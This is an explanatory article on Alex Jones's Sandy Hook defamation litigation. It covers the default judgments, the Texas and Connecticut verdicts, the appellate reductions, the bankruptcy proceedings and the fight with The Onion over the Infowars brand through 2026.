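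The obligation was discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. In March 2020, the Texas Court of Appeals rejected an appeal by Jones in *Jones v. Heslin* (2020) and awarded Heslin $22,250 in legal fees as a sanction. In September 2021, Judge Maya Guerra Gamble declared Jones and his company, FSS, liable after finding that they had kept withholding documents in bad faith and that warnings, fines and lesser penalties had not worked.

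The Connecticut dispute is set out in detail by the Connecticut Court of Appeals in *Lafferty v. Jones* (2024). In June 2019 Judge Barbara Bellis found that Jones had failed to produce data and had threatened one of the families' lawyers on air. She took away his right to seek an early dismissal and warned that more of the same could bring a default. On November 15, 2021, she entered one, for three reasons:

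- **Web data.** Jones's side said in 2019 that it had handed over all its analytics, and in 2021 that it could not export the data from Google. It then produced spreadsheets that apparently covered only the main Infowars site.
- **Accounts.** FSS denied keeping the detailed ledgers that the families wanted, but its own accounting manager could easily get them. An outside accountant had also altered summary accounts before the families received them, and the altered versions did not balance.
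- **Confidential testimony.** While one of the plaintiffs was still giving a deposition, a lawyer for FSS used her confidential testimony in a public court filing. The filing asked to question Hillary Clinton, whom Jones's side suspected of being behind the lawsuit.

Jones calls the default judgment a "death penalty" for trivial errors. His lawyers say he sat for depositions and produced tens of thousands of pages, and that the missing records had nothing to do with whether he had defamed anyone. The families wanted the sales figures mainly to show that he lied for profit, which mattered to a claim under Connecticut's consumer-protection law. An appeals court later threw out that claim but left the default judgment in place.

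This is Jones's best argument on the facts, but Bellis answered part of it by finding that the web data also bore on what he had published. The appeals judges agreed that the violations were willful and that she had tried a lighter penalty first. Jones's lawyers had blamed "a shocking degree of disorganization", but the judges replied that the lawyers had cited no evidence for it and that a company that disorganized could hardly have produced so many documents.

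Jones's lawyers argue that the Constitution does not let a judge simply declare falsity and malice in a case about the press, and they call the case the "identical twin" of *Sullivan*. The resemblance is limited, since *The New York Times* had not lost its defense by withholding evidence. They also compare Bellis to the elected judge in *Sullivan*, but Connecticut does not elect its trial judges. Whether the First Amendment limits defaults against broadcasters is a reasonable question, but no court fully answered it in Jones's case. The Connecticut appeals court did not decide it because it held that his lawyers had not argued the point properly.

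### The Texas trial

The Austin jury began hearing evidence in late July 2022. Heslin and Lewis initially asked for more than $150 million, according to *Alex Jones no longer on-the-hook for $50 million* (Vertuno, 2026).

On August 3 Jones conceded that the shooting was real. The parents' lawyer, Mark Bankston, then told him that Jones's lawyers had mistakenly sent Bankston a copy of his phone, with about two years of text messages, and had not taken the necessary steps to protect it after learning of the error. Jones had testified that he had searched the phone for messages about Sandy Hook and found none, but Bankston showed him one. Jones denied having lied and said he had given the phone to his lawyers. The families had been asking for these messages, and whatever Jones's intention, their appearance made it harder to believe that the default judgments against him rested on mere technicalities.

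The jury awarded $4.1 million in compensatory damages for the harm done. It then heard evidence about Jones's wealth before deciding on punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and which Texas law calls exemplary damages. Jones had said that an award of more than $2 million would ruin the company, but Bernard Pettingill, an economist testifying for the parents, estimated that Jones and FSS were together worth between $135 million and $270 million. The range was wide partly because he had incomplete records. The jury added $45.2 million in punitive damages.

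### The Connecticut trial

The Connecticut trial opened in Waterbury on September 13, 2022, with fifteen plaintiffs. Fourteen were relatives of eight of the victims, and the fifteenth was Aldenberg.

All fifteen described the harassment and how it had affected them. Clinton Watts, an expert on social media, testified that Jones's lies about Sandy Hook had reached an audience of at least 550 million on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter between 2012 and 2018. That figure almost certainly counts many people more than once, since it is far larger than the population of the United States, though the appeals court describes it as a number of people.

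Jones testified on September 22 and told the court he was "done saying I'm sorry". Bellis had barred him from mentioning the default or how small a share of his broadcasts concerned Sandy Hook. As a penalty for further discovery violations, she had also barred him from arguing that he had not profited from the subject. He was due to testify again for his own side but refused, saying he would have to choose between perjury, contempt of court and silence that the jury could hold against him. His lawyers called no witnesses.

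In closing, the families' lawyer suggested that jurors calculate the defamation damages by choosing a fair sum for telling one listener a lie about one person, then multiplying it by Watts's audience of 550 million and by the fifteen plaintiffs. At one dollar, the total would have been $8.25 billion. On October 12 the jury awarded $965 million in compensatory damages, roughly $404 million for defamation and $561 million for emotional distress. The defamation damages come to about five cents per listener for each plaintiff. Parker was awarded $120 million of the total and Aldenberg $90 million.

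In November Bellis added $473 million. The largest part was $321.65 million in attorney's fees, which count as a form of punitive damages in Connecticut and equaled almost exactly a third of the jury's award. The rest was $150 million in punitive damages under the consumer-protection law and about $1.5 million in costs.

Jones's lawyers objected that the families had offered no medical evidence or estimate of their losses, leaving the jurors to guess. The appeals court replied that Connecticut law has no fixed measure for emotional distress and that a judge may reduce an award only if it "shocks the sense of justice". That is the law, but it gives juries very little guidance. The Connecticut plaintiffs received an average of $64 million each in compensatory damages, while Heslin and Lewis received about $2 million each for much the same lies. Differences in their suffering cannot plausibly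 explain a ratio of more than thirty to one.

### The appeals

On December 10, 2024, the Connecticut appeals court upheld the default and the jury's award but struck out the $150 million awarded under the state's consumer-protection law, which covers unfair conduct in "trade or commerce". The families argued that Jones's lies were part of his business because they drew the audience to which he sold supplements. The judges accepted that he had lied for profit but held that this did not bring the lies under the law, because the lies did not mention the products and neither the advertising nor the goods had hurt the families. They contrasted the case with an earlier suit by Sandy Hook families over how the maker of Lanza's rifle had advertised the gun.

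The Connecticut Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal in April 2025, and the US Supreme Court also declined in October, without comment. That refusal leaves the judgment in place but does not mean the US Supreme Court agreed with the reasoning behind it.

The Texas appeal took longer. In September 2024 the parties were asking to keep it on hold, according to the Texas Court of Appeals' *Jones v. Heslin* (2024). The main dispute was over the state's limit on punitive damages. As Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Holds Exemplary-Damages Cap Applies* (2026) explains, the limit is the larger of two amounts:

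- $200,000
- 2 × economic damages + noneconomic damages up to $750,000

Economic damages cover measurable losses such as medical bills, while noneconomic damages cover harms such as distress and injury to reputation. The calculation included no economic damages, and the noneconomic damages were above the ceiling, so the limit was $750,000 for each parent.

The limit does not apply if the defendant's conduct amounts to certain crimes, including injury to a disabled person. In September 2022, after the verdict, Heslin and Lewis asked to add such a claim, arguing that Jones had harmed people who already suffered from "severe emotional disturbance". Guerra Gamble allowed it. On August 21, 2026, three appeals judges unanimously ruled that this was a mistake (Casady, *Trial Court's Post-Verdict Error Triggers Major Reduction in Damages for Alex Jones*, 2026). The exception depended on facts that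 the jury had not been asked to decide, and Jones could no longer respond with evidence. The judges also found that the parents had not shown harassment serious enough to lift the limit (Fox 4, *Texas appeals court cuts damages Alex Jones was ordered to pay*, 2026).

Jones's trial lawyer predicted the reduction almost immediately after the verdict. Horvitz & Levy, the law firm that published *Alex Jones gets Sandy Hook family’s Texas verdict reduced on appeal* (2026), also said at the time that Texas law required it. At $750,000 for each of the two parents, punitive damages come to $1.5 million. Adding the unchanged $4.1 million gives $5.6 million. The Associated Press first reported $1.5 million as the whole judgment, then corrected it to about $6 million. The original judgment also included about $0.6 million in interest, which would bring the total to roughly $6.2 million if it still applies.

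| Award | 2022 | After the appeals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Texas: compensatory damages | $4.1 million | $4.1 million |
| Texas: punitive damages | $45.2 million | $1.5 million |
| **Texas total, before interest** | **$49.3 million** | **$5.6 million** |
| Connecticut: compensatory damages | $965 million | $965 million |
| Connecticut: attorney's fees | $321.65 million | $321.65 million |
| Connecticut: costs | $1.49 million | $1.49 million |
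| Connecticut: consumer-protection damages | $150 million | $0 |
| **Connecticut total, before interest** | **$1,438.14 million** | **$1,288.14 million** |

The Connecticut judgment is therefore about $1.29 billion before any later interest. Reports that still give $1.4 billion use the figure from before the 2024 reduction. The $1.25 billion in ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026) seems to come from rounding the original award down to $1.4 billion and subtracting the $150 million.

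The Texas ruling rested on the damages limit and left Jones liable for defamation, but he called it "a gigantic victory for the First Amendment". He said he would ask the Texas Supreme Court, which can decline to hear the case, to throw out the remaining damages. Bankston called the ruling "irrelevant" compared with the Connecticut judgment and said it affected only two of the families' 19 claims. Two more belong to Noah Pozner's parents, whose Texas case was still pending in September 2025. If they seek more than the limit in punitive damages, they will have to argue for an exception before the jury decides.

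## The bankruptcy and the fight over Infowars, 2022–2026

Jones started putting his companies into bankruptcy before a jury had heard any of the Sandy Hook cases. The filings delayed the trials by weeks or months. By the summer of 2026, Infowars had gone off the air, The Onion was still trying to take it over, and Jones had paid the families none of the money he owed them.

### The filings of 2022

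Filing for bankruptcy in the United States immediately halts most lawsuits against the debtor and most attempts to collect debts. Under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, the debtor usually stays in charge, keeps operating and proposes a plan to pay creditors over time. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes control of the debtor's assets, sells them and divides the money among the creditors.

In April 2022, a week before Neil Heslin and Scarlett Lewis were due to face Jones in court, three of his small companies, InfoW, IWHealth and Prison Planet TV, filed for Chapter 11. InfoW estimated its assets at no more than $50,000. The families were suing these companies along with Jones, so the filing pushed the trial back to July. The families responded by dropping the three companies from their lawsuits. That removed the companies' reason for seeking bankruptcy protection, and a judge dismissed the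 bankruptcy case in June.

FSS filed for Chapter 11 on July 29, during the Texas trial. This filing was more serious because FSS employed the staff, produced the show and took in the store's revenue. Christopher Lopez, the federal bankruptcy judge in Houston, let the Texas and Connecticut trials go ahead. Jones himself filed on December 2, after the verdicts, and reported assets of $1 million to $10 million against debts of $1 billion to $10 billion.

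FSS said it also owed about $54 million to PQPR Holdings, a company that Jones and his parents owned through other firms. The families had already sued over this debt, which they called a fiction designed to keep money from them. PQPR claimed a lien on FSS's property, which, if valid, would let it collect from that property before ordinary creditors. FSS had only about $14 million in assets, so PQPR could in theory have taken everything.

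Jones's side answered that PQPR had supplied the supplements and that FSS had fallen behind on paying for them. The store sold many supplements, so a large unpaid bill for stock is plausible. But FSS signed its promissory notes to PQPR in 2020 and 2021, after the families had sued, and Jones had an interest in both companies. Even if the bill was genuine, the lien could still have shielded FSS's assets from the families.

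### A debt that bankruptcy cannot cancel

People file for bankruptcy mainly to obtain a discharge, a court order that cancels their remaining debts. The law makes an exception for debts arising from "willful and malicious injury" to another person, which requires an intent to injure, not just recklessness. In October 2023 Lopez applied the exception to more than $1.1 billion of what Jones owed. He left open whether Jones could discharge some of the rest, including about $324 million in Connecticut attorney's fees and costs.

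This ruling took away most of what Jones could gain from bankruptcy. He could still spread out his payments, but the families could pursue most of the debt for as long as he earned money. That November, the families offered to settle for at least $85 million over ten years, about 6 percent of the original judgments, plus half of anything he earned above $9 million a year. Jones offered $55 million over the same period, and they never reached a deal.

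On June 14, 2024, Lopez converted Jones's personal case to Chapter 7, as Jones had requested, and dismissed the FSS case. Jones kept his main home, which Texas law largely protects from creditors. The trustee, Christopher Murray, took charge of Jones's other assets, including his ownership of FSS.

The two decisions left the families with conflicting interests. In a Chapter 7 case, the trustee divides the proceeds among creditors under set rules, while outside bankruptcy the first creditor to seize an asset can often keep it. Heslin and Lewis quickly went to a Texas state court to collect from FSS. On June 23, Murray asked Lopez to stop such efforts, saying they would interfere with an orderly sale that would send most of the money to the families anyway. In September, Lopez approved the sale of FSS's assets, beginning with an auction in November.

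### The auction

Two bidders competed for the Infowars brand and related property. First United American Companies, which was linked to an online store selling supplements under Jones's name, offered $3.5 million in cash. Global Tetrahedron, The Onion's owner, offered $1.75 million in cash and a promise from Sandy Hook families. Fortune (2024) reported that the lawyer for eight of the families said they had "agreed to forgo a portion of their recovery" to raise the value of the bid. On November 14, Murray named The Onion the winner.

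The promise could make the smaller cash offer better for everyone else. Suppose the families backing The Onion were entitled to three quarters of the sale price and the other creditors to one quarter, and ignore the costs of the sale. The division would then depend on how much the families gave up:

| Bid | Cash price | To the families backing The Onion | To other creditors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
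| Jones-linked company | $3,500,000 | $2,625,000 | $875,000 |
| The Onion, families forgo nothing | $1,750,000 | $1,312,500 | $437,500 |
| The Onion, families forgo one third | $1,750,000 | $875,000 | $875,000 |
| The Onion, families forgo everything | $1,750,000 | $0 | $1,750,000 |

In this example, the other creditors do better with The Onion's bid if the families give up more than a third of their share. If the families give up all of it, the others receive $1.75 million, the same as their quarter of an ordinary $7 million cash bid. Global Tetrahedron valued its own offer at close to $7 million.

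The creditors as a group would still have received half as much cash. The families backing The Onion were willing to accept that loss to get Infowars out of Jones's hands, and they were free to give up their own money. But their concession made the two offers hard to compare, especially because the parties had not published the full terms.

The Onion planned to relaunch Infowars in January 2025 as a parody, with the gun-control group Everytown for Gun Safety as its exclusive advertiser. According to ABC News' *Satire publication The Onion buys Alex Jones' Infowars at auction*, the website went down within hours of the announcement, and Jones broadcast from what he said was a new studio. "They changed all the bidding rules," he complained, according to The Daily Beast, adding that the process had become secret two days earlier. His lawyers objected that Murray had canceled a planned round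 of open bidding after receiving sealed offers. Lopez put the sale on hold the same day, and Jones had the old site running again by the next morning. On November 18 he sued Murray and some of the families, accusing them of colluding over a "Frankenstein" bid.

Lopez rejected the sale on December 10. He found no collusion but concluded that the auction had not produced the best possible bids. His September order had allowed Murray to hold a sealed auction, so Murray had not broken the rules. But without a second round, neither of the two interested buyers had a chance to outbid the other.

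Lopez gained support on this point in January, when the company linked to Jones doubled its offer to $7 million, as CBS News' *Company tied to Alex Jones doubles offer to buy Infowars* reported. By then the company knew what bid it had to beat. It had not known this in November, but it would have in an open round of bidding.

Lopez did not order another auction. On February 5, 2025, he ruled that Murray could no longer sell FSS's assets, because FSS had left bankruptcy when he dismissed its case in June 2024. Murray could sell only Jones's ownership stake in FSS, which was worth much less to a buyer than the brand because FSS owed the families more than a billion dollars. The families had to go to state court to reach the brand, the studio equipment and the website.

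### The receiver and the license

On August 13, 2025, Maya Guerra Gamble, the state judge from the Texas trial, appointed Gregory Milligan of Austin as receiver to take and sell FSS's assets. Michigan Public reported at the time that the families could start receiving payments within weeks or months.

According to Fortune (2025), Jones told his audience the next day that the order was invalid because the trustee in his federal case still controlled FSS's assets. If so, a state judge could not give them to someone else. But Lopez had ruled in February that the trustee could sell only the ownership stake. Jones was also relying on the authority of a trustee he had accused of rigging the auction. He pursued the point in federal court until May 15, 2026, when a judge dismissed his appeal and left the families free to continue in state court (Martínez, 2026, *Judge Says Jones Can't Appeal Infowars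 Bankruptcy Order*).

On April 20, 2026, Global Tetrahedron announced a new deal to license the Infowars brand and website from Milligan for $81,000 a month while he worked toward a sale. The comedian Tim Heidecker would run the parody. Mediaweek reported that the term was six months, which makes the license worth $486,000. It also reported that a court had provisionally approved the deal, but Guerra Gamble's court had not yet held its hearing on approval.

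FSS asked the Texas Third Court of Appeals to stop the license, arguing that it would gut the value of the property (Keller 2026, *Infowars Parent Says The Onion IP Deal Would Gut Asset Value*). The objection is reasonable on its face, because the highest offer for Infowars had come from a company that presumably wanted to sell supplements to Jones's followers, and six months of jokes about them would probably have made the brand less attractive to such a buyer. But the brand would lose much of that value anyway once Jones left and took his audience with him. The objection also carries less weight because the creditors who stand to lose the money support the deal.

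Late on April 29, the night before the hearing, the appeals court granted a stay that barred Milligan from transferring any Infowars assets while the judges considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *The Onion’s Bid for Infowars Is Paused* (2026) reported that the stay also paused a larger appeal over the defamation judgments. Guerra Gamble's hearing then covered only scheduling, and she set another for May 28.

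Jones called the stay "a massive victory". He said the judges were all Democrats and had ruled for him because the plan was so outrageous. Ben Collins, The Onion's chief executive, called it "insane, unprecedented legal stalling". Each reaction appears in KPBS's *The Onion's bid to take over Infowars* (2026) or the Associated Press' *The Onion's bid to take over Alex Jones' Infowars is in limbo* (2026). The stay gave Jones more time but did not settle whether the license was lawful.

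The families asked the Texas Supreme Court on April 30 to lift the stay. The court refused on a Wednesday soon afterward, most likely May 6, as Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal* reported. That left the license blocked until the lower appeals court decided otherwise.

### Infowars goes dark

By then Infowars had already closed. Jones had been predicting the closure since at least March 12, when he told the podcaster Tim Pool that "fake receiverships" and "fake auctions" would shut him down in mid-April. He said Milligan had stopped paying for rent, internet and the satellite link. On April 30 he presented the last Infowars show, 27 years after founding the site. "They're turning the power off at midnight," he told viewers, directing them to a new website, AlexJonesLive, and an app, according to Barrett Media's *Alex Jones Signs Off From Infowars, Vows Immediate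 Return With New Venture*.

The next day the Infowars site displayed the words "Off Air". According to the Star-Telegram's *Infowars shuts down website ahead of pending hearing on Onion takeover*, Jones said there was plenty of money to pay the bills and that Milligan had refused to renew the studio lease and the domain name. The newspaper could not confirm his account of Milligan's orders that day. KUT News' *Texas court reduces Alex Jones' payment to Sandy Hook families* (2026) later described the shutdown as ordered by a court in May, whereas reports from the time describe a receiver who stopped paying the running costs.

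The stay probably contributed to the closure, which left Jones unable to use the brand he had kept from his opponents. Collins and Jones both said the site had to stop because nobody had paid Milligan to use the studio and website. The blocked license would have brought in money from The Onion.

On May 5 the families alleged that Jones, before leaving FSS, had improperly moved Infowars property to his new operation, Alex Jones Live, to keep it from his creditors. They said it included five years of recorded programs and perhaps studio fixtures. They also said that Jones, rather than Milligan, had removed the content from the Infowars website.

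FSS and Jones denied it. FSS told the appeals court that the site shut down because Milligan failed to pay an outside streaming service, and that Jones had a right to "freely compete" with his former outlet (Keller, *Alex Jones Can 'Freely Compete' With Infowars, Court Told*, 2026). Jones said he was entitled to run a site for viewers whom The Onion's version had driven away (Bloomberg Law, *Alex Jones Defends Right to Compete With The Onion’s Infowars*, 2026). He urged the judges to leave the stay in place.

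Jones is right that he may compete. The judgments require him to pay money but do not forbid him to broadcast, and a business has no automatic claim on the future work of its best-known presenter. But the right to start a new show does not entitle him to FSS's recordings or equipment, which the families could otherwise have sold. The explanation about the streaming service is also incomplete, because an unpaid bill could stop the video but would not by itself remove years of articles from a website.

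Who owns the new business matters more to the families than who took the recordings. KPBS summarized Jones's stated plan as rebuilding "under new ownership". Creditors can seize a debtor's property, but they ordinarily cannot seize a company that someone else owns, even if the debtor works there. Texas law also protects most wages from garnishment, in which a creditor takes money directly from a debtor's pay. If Jones works for a company that he neither owns nor controls, the families may find it harder to collect from his income than from Infowars. They could still argue that the owner is only a front for him.

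Chris Mattei, a lawyer for nine of the families, nevertheless promised to claim "every dime" Jones makes for the rest of his life. Mattei also said that Jones was left with only "an iPhone and a fancy microphone", according to WTTW News' *The Onion’s New Parody of Alex Jones’ Infowars* (2026). This understates what Jones still had. Before the shutdown he had set up the new app and several websites, including a store for supplements and clothing, and a new studio was nearly ready. His personal X account, which none of the court cases affected, had 4.5 million followers.

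### The parody and the old studio

The Onion stopped waiting for the courts and launched its parody on its own website on July 2, 2026. The first material included a fake pill that a host recommends as a replacement for breathing and a long debate about how many Bozo the Clowns there are. Collins said the writers were copying the methods Infowars used to make people "addicted to outrage" and to the hope that a product would save their lives.

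By mid-August the parody had about 218,000 followers on Instagram, 73,000 on TikTok and 140,000 on YouTube, according to *The Onion's New InfoWars Is a Hotbed of Edgy Comedy* (Cobb, 2026). Those are good figures for six weeks, but together they come to less than a tenth of Jones's following on X. Cobb described the project as moving beyond mockery of Jones and becoming a home for alternative comedy. That may help it last, since a parody of a program that no longer exists could run out of material.

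The Onion said it would start by giving the families $100,000 from sales of merchandise that combined its logo with the Infowars name. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the roughly $1.29 billion Connecticut judgment. Jones had still paid them nothing. Mattei said the families had at first wanted Infowars closed forever but had come to prefer turning it to "some social good".

A ruling on August 21, 2026, cut the Texas damages to about $6 million, but this made little difference to the total Jones owed. The Onion's attempt to take over the Infowars brand was still before a Travis County court that day, KUT News reported.

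In July, Collins expected The Onion to gain control of the old Infowars studio in Austin soon. Robbie Parker, one of the bereaved fathers, planned to sit in Jones's old seat and read from his book about fighting Jones. But on September 24, Alex Jones Live's *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (2026) announced that Jones was moving back into the studio, his main broadcasting base for more than 15 years.
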